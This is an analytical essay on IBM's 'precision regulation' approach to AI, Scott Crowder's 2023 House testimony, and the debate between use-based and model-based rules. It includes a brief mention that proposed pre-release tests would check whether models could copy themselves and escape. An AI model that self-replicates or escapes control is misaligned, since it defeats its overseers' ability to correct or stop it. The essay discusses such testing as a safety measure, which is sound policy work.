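# Scott Crowder's March 2023 House testimony and IBM's "precision regulation" of AI

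## What did Scott Crowder tell the House subcommittee about AI rules?

IBM uses the term "precision regulation" for laws that target specific uses of artificial intelligence (AI), with stricter rules for riskier uses. The company described this approach in a 2020 policy paper. On March 8, 2023, Scott Crowder, a vice president in IBM's quantum computing business, testified at a House of Representatives hearing called "Advances in AI: Are We Ready For a Tech Revolution?" The testimony was mostly about quantum computing, but a footnote in Crowder's written statement cited the 2020 paper.

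AI laws can be use-based or model-based. Use-based rules depend on what someone does with a system. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI might have to test the system for bias, while a publisher that uses the same software to summarize manuscripts would have no duties. Model-based rules depend on properties of the model itself, such as its capabilities or the amount of computation used to train it, regardless of how anyone later uses it. Precision regulation is a use-based approach. The choice matters most for general-purpose models, which IBM's papers call "foundation models." Developers train these models on broad data, and other people can then adapt them to many tasks. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which ran on such a model, a little over three months before the hearing.

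The hearing was the first of the new Congress for the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired it, and Gerald Connolly of Virginia was the ranking Democrat. Mace read an opening statement about ethics and legal accountability, then disclosed that ChatGPT had written it. According to the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023), the session lasted a little over an hour and a half. Besides Crowder, the subcommittee heard from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive and chair of the nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project; Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at MIT; and Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organization in Washington.

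Crowder testified as the quantum computing witness. IBM's short biography, *Scott Crowder*, describes his job as leading the commercialization of quantum computing and building a workforce for it. Mace said the subcommittee wanted to learn how quantum computing might some day change what AI models can do. Crowder (2017) had told two House science subcommittees that quantum computing was "a radically different computing paradigm", a phrase he repeated almost word for word in 2023. Other people at IBM handled AI policy. Christina Montgomery (2023), the company's chief privacy and trust officer, presented its case for AI rules to the Senate in May 2023. Crowder never said that Congress should regulate uses of AI and not the technology, a formula that comes from Montgomery's testimony.

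### The statement

Crowder (2023), in *Opening Statement*, began by saying that IBM Quantum aimed to bring usable quantum computers to industry and research and to make digital infrastructure "quantum safe", or secure against attack by such machines. Crowder argued that companies everywhere run into problems that ordinary ("classical") computers will never handle well, however large they get. Quantum computers work on these problems using qubits, units of information that follow the rules of quantum physics, instead of the bits used by classical computers. IBM had put a five-qubit machine on the cloud seven years earlier and now had systems of more than 400 qubits. It had deployed over 60 systems, and its 500,000 registered users had published more than 2,000 research papers.

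Crowder described AI as one application of quantum computing. He explained that quantum algorithms find patterns in data differently from classical ones, so a quantum model for detecting fraud "may be better" at catching real fraud and at not flagging honest transactions. A data scientist could choose the quantum model, a classical AI model or some combination. Crowder also mentioned Boeing, which was exploring the design of composite materials for wings, and the physics laboratory CERN. All of this work was still research. Later in the hearing, Crowder said that nobody had yet shown a practical use for a quantum computer, so the promised gains for AI were also a forecast.

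Crowder then asked Congress to reauthorize the National Quantum Initiative, the federal research program it created in 2018, and to spend more on research into using quantum computers for "mission critical applications". According to the written statement, the initiative began as a leading public investment at $1.27 billion. (The transcript of the spoken version has $1.7 billion, probably a slip by the speaker or the stenographer.) By 2023, Crowder said, planned public investment worldwide exceeded $30 billion, with China at $15 billion. The comparison is not quite even, since it sets one American program at its launch against every country's plans five years later, but the Chinese figure alone supports Crowder's point. IBM's *An American Competitiveness Agenda* (2023), published the month before the hearing, also called for reauthorization that year.

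Only after this did Crowder turn to what the statement calls "ethical and trustworthy AI", in two short paragraphs and part of a closing sentence. Trust is the key to adoption, the argument ran, and trust starts with effective risk management. Companies therefore "must have strong internal governance processes". Crowder named two of them:

- a lead AI ethics official who is responsible for the company's strategy on trustworthy AI;
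- an AI ethics board that acts as a central clearinghouse of resources to guide that strategy.

Crowder said that IBM had both and that it kept urging other companies to do the same. He also called it important to establish best practices for reducing bias in AI, similar to a framework that BSA, a software industry association, had published in 2021.

The words "precision regulation" appear in Crowder's written statement only in footnote 5, as part of a web address on IBM's site. The footnote is attached to the sentence about the ethics official and the ethics board. It gives only the address, while footnote 6, for the bias framework, also gives a title. Crowder did not say the words at the hearing, either in his opening remarks or in answer to a question. A member of Congress who read footnote 5 without following the link would not have learned from it what the policy was.

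Crowder cited the paper that calls for precision regulation, but only to support a point about how companies should organize themselves. Crowder did not mention the paper's proposals for legislation, so it would be a stretch to report that Crowder called for precision regulation before the House.

The "must" in the passage on companies seems to refer to voluntary good practice, although read alone it could mean a legal duty. The next sentences describe what IBM had done of its own accord and what it advocated to others in the industry. Crowder did not ask Congress to require an ethics official or a board, or propose a penalty for companies without one. He was even less specific about bias, and did not say whether an industry association, a standards body, a regulator or someone else should establish the best practices.

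Crowder made only one remark about government rules on AI, at the very end of the testimony: countries "will also need to invest time and energy in developing an appropriate regulatory ...", one that supports the adoption of trustworthy AI "regardless of the underlying compute technology". Crowder was speaking of countries in general and did not mention a bill or an agency, or define "appropriate". Crowder was more specific when requesting quantum funding, naming a statute, telling Congress what to do with it and giving figures.

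The "compute technology" in the closing phrase means hardware, though the phrase sounds a little like IBM's later line about regulating uses and not technology. Crowder had opened the passage by saying that ethical and trustworthy AI matters equally "whether classical compute or quantum compute underpins the solution", and the ending repeats the point. For example, a lender's AI should meet the same standard on a quantum machine as on an ordinary one. That principle is compatible with use-based rules, and equally with rules based on what a model can do, because those can apply whatever kind of machine the model runs on. Nothing in the testimony shows which of the two Crowder preferred.

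### The questions

Ten members took a turn at questioning, and three of them put questions to Crowder. None of the three asked about AI regulation.

William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about the most promising uses of AI at work and its likely effect on industries such as finance. Crowder replied that foundation models could do more than write a haiku or a speech, since the same techniques work on "language-like things" in other fields, such as tables of financial data. Banks lose money whenever they wrongly decline a traveler's credit card, so even a small drop in false alarms is worth a lot to them. Crowder came closest here to the problem that general-purpose models pose for use-based rules, which is that one model can have many different uses, but presented this versatility as a commercial opportunity and drew no conclusion about regulation. In the same answer, Crowder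 said that AI should augment people and not replace them, and that the United States was good at funding basic science but also needed to encourage its workforce to use the technology, not just develop it.

Timmons then said that businesses would inevitably try to cut costs by replacing workers with technology, and asked how the country should manage that. "I don't know if I have a perfect answer for it," Crowder said. He suggested that companies do better when they automate low-value tasks and free their staff for other work.

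Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what quantum computing would do to encrypted data. Crowder answered that a quantum computer will eventually break much of the cryptography that now protects key exchange and digital signatures. He said researchers already had replacement algorithms that neither quantum nor classical computers are good at cracking, and that the hard part would be moving everyone to them. The move was urgent, he said, because an adversary can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it years later.

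Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, had just asked Schmidt whether the cost of equipment limited who could get AI. He then asked Crowder about quantum computers, seemingly with the same question in mind. Crowder said the machines ran in regular data centers but were large and very hard to calibrate, and that how to keep them running was a major trade secret. IBM therefore sold access over the cloud instead of selling the systems. He said more than 200 partners could use about 26 machines this way, and that IBM chose carefully which regions it did business in and whom it worked with. This was the only point at which Crowder described actual limits on who may use a powerful technology. IBM had set those limits itself, for quantum hardware, and Burlison did not ask whether the law should impose similar ones on AI. Crowder was then asked whether he knew of Chinese students gleaning data from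 joint projects at American universities, and he said he had no personal knowledge of it.

Burlison last asked about real-world applications. Crowder said a quantum computer would be of practical use when it did better than a simulation of it or than "just using classical computers". No one had proved that yet, but Crowder expected it by the middle of the decade. In his opening statement, he had given the same date for systems of 4,000 qubits.

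The forecast about size was wrong. In November, IBM (2026) announced plans for a 520-qubit processor and for scaling past 1,000 qubits in 2027. The forecast about use came roughly true by Crowder's own definition, though a little late. In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago reported a 15-minute quantum computation beyond the practical reach of leading classical methods. *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) describes three such experiments on IBM machines, including this one. But the Chicago task was a variant of a standard benchmark, not a problem that any business needed to solve, and *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* (Vellante, 2026) reports that IBM aims to demonstrate an impact on industry in 2028.

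### What the committee and the press took from it

Members directed their questions about regulation that afternoon to the other witnesses. Mace asked Schmidt how to keep AI safe without stifling innovation, and Connolly questioned Mądry about Congress's reluctance to regulate technology companies. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, asked Hickok about racial bias, although Crowder's statement had recommended a framework on bias.

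The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), a press release from the day after the hearing, includes two passages from Crowder: his explanation of how quantum computing could improve AI and his answer to Timmons about the workforce. It omits the ethics official, the ethics board and the regulatory environment.

Reporters mostly passed over Crowder. Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech* covers the other three witnesses but not Crowder, and Broadband Breakfast's *Oversight Committee Members Concerned About New AI, As Witnesses Propose Some Solutions* (2023) mentions only Mądry and Schmidt. Hickok's organization, CAIDP, collected extracts from four press reports on its page about the hearing, *Advances in AI* (2023), but none of the extracts quotes him. The trade publication MeriTalk reported, without naming Crowder, that the witnesses "unanimously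 agreed" that AI needed guardrails before widespread deployment. The transcript doesn't support that claim, because Crowder said that companies need internal governance and countries need suitable regulation, but not that either should come before deployment.

Crowder may also have given the subcommittee written answers that the public has not seen. At the end of the hearing, Mace gave members five legislative days to submit written questions for the record. The index of the printed record lists two sets for Crowder, one from Mace and one from Connolly, but the record contains neither the questions nor any answers. Crowder testified to the same subcommittee again in June 2025, on quantum computers and encryption, and the transcript of that hearing, the House Oversight Committee's *Preparing for the Quantum Age* (2025), also leaves such documents out, with a note that they "may be available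 upon request". The Senate did publish the written answers of its IBM witness, Montgomery (2023), dated June 5. At the 2023 House hearing, Connolly had spoken about the government's regulatory role and Mace's opening statement had called for a clear legal framework, so either could well have asked Crowder in writing what nobody asked in the room.

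## What does "precision regulation" require, and of whom?

Crowder's fifth footnote links to *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper that Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc wrote for IBM in January 2020. The two ran the company's new policy group, the IBM Policy Lab, from Washington and Brussels. They asked five things of companies that supply or use AI, and asked more where the risk of harm is greater, but they were much vaguer about which of the five should be legal duties. Christina Montgomery was clearer in the Senate in 2023, asking Congress to write several of the five into law, along with one duty that does not depend on how anyone uses a model.

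### The 2020 paper

Hagemann and Leclerc rest their framework on three "pillars". The first is accountability, in proportion to the risk of the application and the role of the company. The second is transparency about where a company uses AI, how it uses it and why the system reaches its results. The third is fairness and security, which companies confirm by testing for bias before deployment and again during use. Five demands on companies follow from these:

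- Companies name a lead AI ethics official, who answers for internal guidance and for bodies such as an ethics board.
- They assess how much harm a system could do, and look harder at the riskier ones ("different rules for different risks").
- They make the purpose of an AI system clear to consumers and businesses. They need not reveal source code or trade secrets, and low-risk uses may not need the same disclosure.
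- If a system makes decisions or recommendations that could matter a lot to someone, it can explain how and why it reached them. Companies keep audit trails for the data behind it.
- They test for fairness, bias, robustness and security, both before sale or deployment and afterwards, and fix what they find.

The paper also divides companies by role. "Providers" contribute research, tools or APIs (interfaces through which one company's software can call on another's), while "owners" train, control, operate or own the models in commercial use. A company can be both. The aim is to give responsibility to whoever has the most control over preventing the harm, but most of the five demands fall on both groups. Only owners have to ensure that a system's use complies with laws on discrimination, privacy, employment and the like, and for many uses they should also keep monitoring or retesting it after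 release.

This split suited IBM's business. In *IBM Response to NIST RFI*, Montgomery and Rossi (2021) told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, that many of IBM's AI products were general-purpose tools that clients trained on their own data. A bank that trained such a tool was an owner, so the heavier duties fell on the bank. The split is also reasonable, because the bank knows what the system is for and IBM may not.

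Montgomery and Rossi equated providers with developers and owners with deployers in a footnote, but the pairs do not quite match. The 2020 paper lists training a model among the owner's tasks, while a developer in the 2021 comments designs and builds the system. A company that trains a large model and sells access to it through an API is simply a developer under the 2021 terms, but under the 2020 terms it is a provider because of the API and arguably also an owner because of the training. This mismatch hardly mattered while clients trained their own systems, but general-purpose models are already trained when clients get them.

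### The risk assessment

Under the 2020 paper every provider and owner begins with a quick assessment of a system's potential for harm. It looks at four things:

1. The intended use. An error in a loan decision does more damage than an error in a film recommendation.
2. The end user. A radiologist may notice a mistake that a patient would miss.
3. The end user's reliance on the system. Someone who treats its output as one opinion among several is less exposed than someone who simply follows it.
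4. The degree of automation, meaning how far people take part in the decision.

If the quick assessment suggests a higher risk, the company does a more detailed one. For high-risk uses, it documents the process in detail, makes it auditable and keeps the records for a minimum period. Some low-risk uses need only a cursory assessment.

Hagemann and Leclerc do not explain how to weigh the four factors against each other, where high risk begins, how long the minimum period is or who does the auditing. The bigger weakness is that companies rate the risk of their own systems. A company that gives its system a low rating avoids the fuller assessment, and the scheme makes nobody responsible for checking that rating.

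### What governments would do

The paper recommends that governments do three things. They should have standards bodies, such as NIST or its European counterpart CENELEC, bring interested parties together to agree on definitions, benchmarks and standards. They should support and help pay for testbeds, where researchers, companies and affected communities evaluate AI under controlled conditions. And they should encourage companies to adopt recognized standards voluntarily, for instance through "liability safe harbor protections". These would reduce a company's legal exposure if its system later did harm, by an amount that depended on whether and how the company had certified its compliance with a standard.

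IBM's "Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence" can fairly be read as proposing a legal duty to disclose while leaving bias testing voluntary. The paper says that "requiring" disclosure should be the default expectation for many companies. It says governments can encourage bias testing "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", because companies can follow agreed standards and best practices instead. It also calls for existing bans on discrimination to keep applying when a machine helps make the decision. For the ethics official, the risk assessment and the explanations, the paper uses only "should", which could mean either a legal duty or a voluntary practice.

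IBM was fairly open about why it wanted rules. In *The next frontier in tech policy*, Brody and Carville (2020) quote Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, warning that if industry refused or waited, governments would eventually react to some event with "prescriptive, top-down regulation". Brody and Carville describe the aim as rules stricter than industry might write alone but milder than governments might write.

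### The survey

The paper reports that 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans prefer "a precision regulation approach for technology". The figures come from *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020), an online survey of 3,259 adults in the United States and six European countries. Morning Consult conducted the survey for IBM two weeks before the paper came out, and the question used IBM's own name for its policy.

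I would be wrong to treat these figures as support for the paper's framework.

The question was about technology in general, not AI, and offered only two approaches: precision regulation, which "carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology", and broad regulation, which "bans the use of the entire technology". Only 7% of Americans and 9% of Europeans chose the ban, while 31% and 21% did not know. Neither approach matched the views of people who wanted licenses for AI developers or safety rules for every AI product.

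The contrast with a ban came from IBM's earlier arguments about facial recognition. In *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, an earlier IBM post, Montgomery and Hagemann objected to "blanket bans" on the technology, including the bans on government use that some cities had passed. A ban was a real alternative in that debate, but hardly anyone was proposing one for AI as a whole.

In a more useful survey question, Morning Consult asked about the five demands one by one, as "proposals to regulate artificial intelligence". Majorities of both Americans and Europeans supported each of them. Bias testing had the support of 65% of Americans and 74% of Europeans. The ethics official, the measure Crowder later recommended to the House, was the least popular, at 57% and 70%. Hagemann and Leclerc cite the public's support for "regulations" such as bias testing on the same page where they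 argue that bias testing needs no new regulatory requirements.

### From the paper to the Senate

IBM moved away from that argument the following year. In May 2021, IBM employees Dortch and Hobson asked governments to require bias testing and assessments for high-risk systems, such as those used in courts. They also wanted a ban on using high-risk AI for mass surveillance or racial discrimination. In September, Montgomery and Rossi added that any requirement to assess systems before deployment should focus on the owners of the most dangerous systems.

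BSA's *Confronting Bias*, the bias framework that Crowder later held up as a model, came in between. BSA represented IBM, among other companies (Brody, 2021, *Software Companies Seek AI Law Before Congress Goes It Alone*). The framework is a voluntary guide to impact assessments, which are documented studies of how a system could affect people. But BSA (2021) released it with a call for laws requiring companies to perform such assessments for high-risk uses. Crowder told the House about the guide but not the call for laws.

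Montgomery testified on May 16, 2023, ten weeks after Crowder. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, compared AI to a wrench, which can help assemble a desk or an airplane. She argued that the rules for desks and airplanes depend on their use and not mainly on the wrench, so Congress should govern AI "in specific use-cases, not regulating the technology itself". The 2020 paper has the same idea but not this wording.

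Three of Montgomery's requests would clearly create law or official guidance:

- The government would define which uses are high-risk, so that companies would no longer decide this for themselves.
- Congress would set disclosure requirements, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can reach a human.
- Companies would have to conduct impact assessments for higher-risk uses, including tests for bias, and attest that they had done so.

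Montgomery also repeated Crowder's passage on internal governance almost word for word. The one addition, "(or be required to have)" after "must have", leaves room for a legal duty.

In her written answers to senators, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) said she wanted federal rules to override state laws on similar concerns. Agencies with technical expertise would enforce the rules, and individuals would get no new right to sue. IBM also saw no need for a new liability framework, since courts could work out most questions under existing common law. Montgomery's list of measures does not include the 2020 safe harbor.

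One request in the testimony does not fit the wrench comparison. Montgomery wanted the law to require AI developers to disclose technical information about how they built a model and how it performs, "as well as the data used to train it". She did not limit this duty to high-risk uses, so it would apply even if every customer used the model to recommend restaurants. IBM's proposal is therefore mostly use-based, with a modest model-based part. Developers would have to disclose information but would not need permission to release a model.

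IBM had made a similar exception before, when it asked in its facial recognition post for export controls, especially on products that can match one face against many. Such controls depend partly on the buyer and the use, but also on what the product can do.

### Two products on one model

Montgomery contrasted a chatbot that gives restaurant recommendations with systems that support decisions on credit, housing or employment. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A small company uses the model for a restaurant chatbot, and an employer uses it to rank job applicants. The table shows what each would have to do under the two versions of IBM's proposal.

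| Company | 2020 paper | 2023 testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Ethics official, quick risk assessment, audit trails for training data, bias tests. Bias tests voluntary; legal status of the rest unclear. | Disclosure of how it built the model, how the model performs and what data it used. Law. |
| Restaurant chatbot company | Ethics official, cursory risk assessment, some bias testing, perhaps no disclosure. Nothing clearly a new law. | Notice to users that they are talking to an AI system. Law. |
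| Employer | Ethics official, detailed and auditable assessment, disclosure, explanations, bias tests before and during use. Disclosure probably law; bias tests voluntary; the rest unclear. | Impact assessment with bias tests, and a statement that the employer has done it. Law, if hiring is on the official list. |

The 2023 column leaves out the ethics official and ethics board, which Montgomery wanted all three companies to have, whether or not the law required them. Existing discrimination law applies to the employer in both versions.

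The chatbot easily passes the 2020 assessment. It runs without human supervision, which counts against it, but a bad recommendation only leads to a disappointing dinner. Yet its maker has a firmer legal duty under the 2023 version, because Montgomery wanted people to know whenever they are interacting with AI, however trivial the subject.

How much the hiring tool is relied on depends largely on the recruiter. Reliance is low if the recruiter reads every application and glances at the ranking afterwards. If the recruiter interviews the top ten and never opens the rest, the software is in effect rejecting people. Under the 2020 paper, the employer judges how much its own staff rely on the tool, and has an obvious reason to understate it. An official list of high-risk uses would remove most of that discretion. Montgomery did not supply such a list, but her contrast with the restaurant chatbot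 suggests that hiring would be on it.

The 2020 assessment is hardest for the developer because it starts from the intended use. The developer's model has no single intended use, and the developer may not know that one customer is using it to recommend restaurants and another to screen applicants.

BSA explains in more detail than either IBM document who should test the hiring tool for bias. If the developer supplies the same fixed model to every customer, the developer bears most of the responsibility for managing the model's risks. If the employer retrains the model on its own data, they share the responsibility. If the developer builds a custom model from the employer's data, the employer bears most of it. The source of the data matters because a model can learn old prejudices from it. BSA cites a British medical school that trained a system on its past admissions decisions, which had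 disfavored women and racial minorities, and the system disfavored them too. An employer that trained a model on its past hiring could easily repeat the mistake.

BSA also recommends that people affected by consequential decisions be able to appeal. Montgomery's proposals would not give a rejected job applicant that right to appeal. The applicant could complain to a regulator or sue under existing discrimination law, but could not sue the employer merely for skipping the impact assessment. If the applicant's state had its own law on AI in hiring, the federal rules might override it.

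The employer also depends on the developer. It cannot assess a model properly without knowing something about the training data and how well the model works for different groups of people. BSA's guide therefore advises developers to give deployers enough documentation to do their own assessments, and Montgomery's disclosure duty would have made part of that advice law. But in the list of measures she sent to senators three weeks later, Montgomery mentioned disclosure only for "consumer-facing uses of AI". She did not withdraw the developer's duty, and may just have shortened the list. Without that duty, the employer would be legally responsible for assessing the hiring tool, but the developer could decide how much the employer learned about it.

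## Can rules on uses deal with general-purpose models?

Use-based rules work well when a known company uses a model for a known purpose, such as ranking job applicants. They are much weaker when a product has no declared purpose, or when the danger comes from a capability that anyone with the model could use. IBM's argument is persuasive mainly because of the first kind of case.

### IBM's case

The right rules for a model depend on how it is used, as with Montgomery's wrench. The same model may draft emails in one office and help decide mortgage applications in another. A single standard will probably be too strict for the emails or too lax for the mortgages.

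Montgomery, Francesca Rossi and Joshua New applied this reasoning to general-purpose models in a white paper of May 2023, *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models*. Their summary, IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, accepts that the models bring new risks, such as "hallucination" (plausible falsehoods), and can make existing ones worse. It still recommends rules that are "technology neutral" and "appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems". The guide asks policymakers to promote transparency, keep their approaches flexible, distinguish between business models and study emerging risks carefully. The last request leaves room for risks that rules on deployers would miss, but it asks policymakers only to study such risks, not to regulate them.

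The focus on deployers makes sense because they know things that developers don't. A bank knows who applies for its loans, how a refusal affects them and whether its loan officers ever overrule the software. Even when the fault is in the model itself, the harm depends on how the model is used. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) makes this point about hallucination, arguing that "use" is the primary determinant of possible risks. For example, an invented fact that would be harmless in a short story could do a great deal of damage in a medical record.

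IBM also argues that much of the necessary law already exists. Montgomery told senators that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is responsible today, whether it relied on a tool or a person. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, later said much the same about banking, healthcare and telecom rules, PYMNTS reported. But when Senator Chris Coons objected that the existing agencies lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed, Montgomery agreed. So Congress need not start from nothing, but the present agencies may not be equipped to regulate AI.

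Rules tied to a technology go out of date. CEPA, a policy research organization, points out that rail safety rules survived the change from steam to diesel and electric trains because regulators had written them about railway safety, not steam. But lists of high-risk uses can also go out of date. Senator Cory Booker told Montgomery that nobody knows all the highest-risk uses of AI yet, and a use missing from the list gets no special scrutiny until someone adds it.

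### One model under many products

At the House hearing where Crowder testified, Aleksander Mądry described what he called an AI supply chain. A few companies "upstream" can afford to train the largest models, and many companies "downstream" build products on them. In Mądry's example, a developer trains a model that can summarize text, and another company turns it into a hiring tool that screens résumés.

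Mądry saw several problems with this arrangement. If an upstream model has a bias or suddenly goes offline, every product built on it may be affected. Products that combine several AI systems are harder to predict and audit, and it is unclear who is liable when one of them fails. The few upstream companies also gain power over where and how everyone else can use AI. In written testimony quoted by MIT News, Mądry concluded that AI "is not particularly well-suited for deployment through complex supply chains".

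Use-based rules can address the liability problem reasonably well if lawmakers divide duties between developer and deployer according to who controls the data and the model, roughly as BSA's guide does. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) finds that the supply chain of generative AI does not fit assumptions behind existing rules, but still recommends that regulation target use cases and their impact.

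Shared faults are harder to deal with. Suppose 500 employers use hiring tools built on one model, and the model scores applicants with foreign degrees too low. Under a use-based rule, each employer pays for its own assessment. Some will miss the fault, and those that find it can complain or change suppliers, but only the developer can repair the model for everyone. It would be cheaper and more reliable to make the developer test for the fault once, and leave each employer to test how the tool works on its own applicants. IBM's framework is even less suited to outages, since 500 low-risk uses can fail together even if none of them warrants strict rules.

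Mądry called regulation "a very important tool" but warned against rushing it, and he did not conclude that Congress should regulate models. He wanted the government to start by asking companies what their algorithms are for and how anyone would know whether they work. He also said that the country should not abdicate AI to the big technology companies.

Merve Hickok went further, telling the same subcommittee that guardrails have to begin at the data and design stages. Hickok (2023) wrote in *Testimony and Statement for the Record* that because AI can amplify risk to a catastrophic scale, "waiting until harms emerge may be too late". She asked Congress for legislation on transparency, bias and accountability, and suggested Representative Ted Lieu's proposal for an agency as a starting point.

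IBM could reply that use-based rules also influence how models are designed, through customer demand. A bank that must test its lending software for bias will want a supplier that has already tested it. This works if the bank can choose among suppliers and understands what they tell it, so it works less well if, as Mądry expected, only a handful of companies make the underlying models. Montgomery's disclosure duty on developers would help, but it is the part of IBM's proposal that regulates models rather than uses.

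Hickok also worried that one system's mistake would become another's input. A wrong credit score might lead a landlord's software to reject a tenant, whose unstable address then counts against a job application. Separate assessments of the lending, housing and hiring systems could each show an acceptable error rate and still miss the person rejected by all three. A use-based regulator could look for such links, but IBM's proposal doesn't call for this.

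IBM's division of labor is least convincing for consumer chatbots, which developers offer directly to the public rather than through a bank or employer. Senator Richard Blumenthal noted in May 2023 that ChatGPT and Google's Bard would answer questions about drug interactions. The companies had not sold these products as medical devices, but people could still use them for medical advice. A law based on declared purpose would miss this use, while one based on foreseeable use would require the developer to make a single product meet the rules for medicine, law, finance and everything else people ask about. That would be close to regulating the model itself.

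### A use-based rule in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of IBM's approach because it covers hiring, a use that Montgomery singled out, and requires something like the bias testing she recommended. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates beforehand. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8, a common warning threshold in American discrimination cases. The employer must publish the ratio even if it is low, but the law does not itself ban the tool.

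For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

The 95% of employers that published nothing weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means roughly that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that decides its recruiters don't rely on the software that much can legally publish nothing. Outsiders can't tell such an employer from one that is breaking the law or has no tool at all, a condition Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported impact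 ratios above 0.8. Perhaps the tools were fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to them.

The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, then audited the city department responsible for the law. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. Three quarters of the state auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 help line did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

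Much of this comes from bad drafting and weak administration. The city could cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight recruiters say they give it, and make employers file a statement even when they think they are exempt. It could also train its call handlers. The law would still be use-based after these changes. IBM's 2020 risk assessment has the same flaw, since it also lets the employer judge how much its staff rely on a tool.

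But a better law would still leave part of the problem. Private companies use AI internally, and rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so complaints are a poor way to find violations. A city also has far more employers to inspect than the world has developers of leading models. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned the 2023 Senate hearing that even if Congress created ten new agencies, companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. Regulators enforcing model-based rules would need both too, although they would at least know which companies to inspect.

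General-purpose models add another gap. Local Law 144 covers tools that produce a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to summarize 200 résumés, the summaries may favor some applicants over others, but they probably fall outside the definition because they are prose. So even a law about a single use can depend on assumptions about the technology.

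### Dangers that come before a use

Eric Schmidt told the House subcommittee that platforms should know where content comes from and who their users are, and that they should publish how their algorithms work and be held to what they publish. Beyond that, he trusted American companies and scientists to build the technology, and said Congress could then "work on the edges where you have misuse". He joked that Europe would lead in regulation and therefore in nothing else.

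Yet Schmidt's own testimony contains a good argument for acting earlier, which is also the main case for model-based rules. Asked whether the cost of equipment kept AI away from criminals, he said that training a model is very expensive but that a trained model can run on a laptop, and that he expected terrorists to use the technology. Someone planning an attack will ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment. The attack is already illegal, and courts can punish the attacker if the police find them, but they can't recall copies of the model from strangers' laptops. Only the developer can test the model for dangerous abilities and withhold it before copies spread.

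Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a proposal of this kind at the Senate hearing in May 2023. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman wanted a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. Models would have to pass tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman did not think the models of the time needed licenses, and he wanted to spare startups, researchers and open-source projects.

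Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line would be. Altman said the easiest measure was the computation used to train a model, though the threshold would have to move as algorithms improved. He preferred a line based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. When Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid a capability or only the harmful act, Altman said it should forbid both.

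In her written testimony, Montgomery called it "a serious error" to regulate AI "in a vacuum" rather than by its application. She was less firm under questioning. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed an AI agency, she said she didn't think so. When he asked whether companies should need a license to produce AI tools, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes", then returned to the need to define risks. Later she agreed with Booker that one could imagine needing a specialized agency, but described it as imposing requirements "on the uses of the technology".

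Senator Mazie Hirono told Montgomery that a "use model" would not be enough, because the same tool could be used for a joke or for something like election fraud. Hirono's time was running out, and Montgomery did not reply. IBM could easily answer that these are different uses, so the law can punish fraud without restricting jokes. The objection is stronger if it is about timing, because someone has to decide whether a model is safe to release before anyone has used it for either purpose.

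Testing before release also has limits. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that nobody can fully specify AI systems' behavior in advance because they can take on so many tasks in so many settings, and that rules built around capabilities and early testing will therefore miss harms that emerge in real use. This is a good reason to keep monitoring a model after release, but the tests are still worth running because they do reveal some dangerous abilities.

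In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

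A purely use-based rule would have done little in April. Attackers and defenders need much the same skill, because the flaws attackers exploit are the ones defenders need to fix. Existing law already bans the criminal use, and nobody wants to ban the defensive one. Defenders got a head start because Anthropic acted on what the model could do before the public had access to it.

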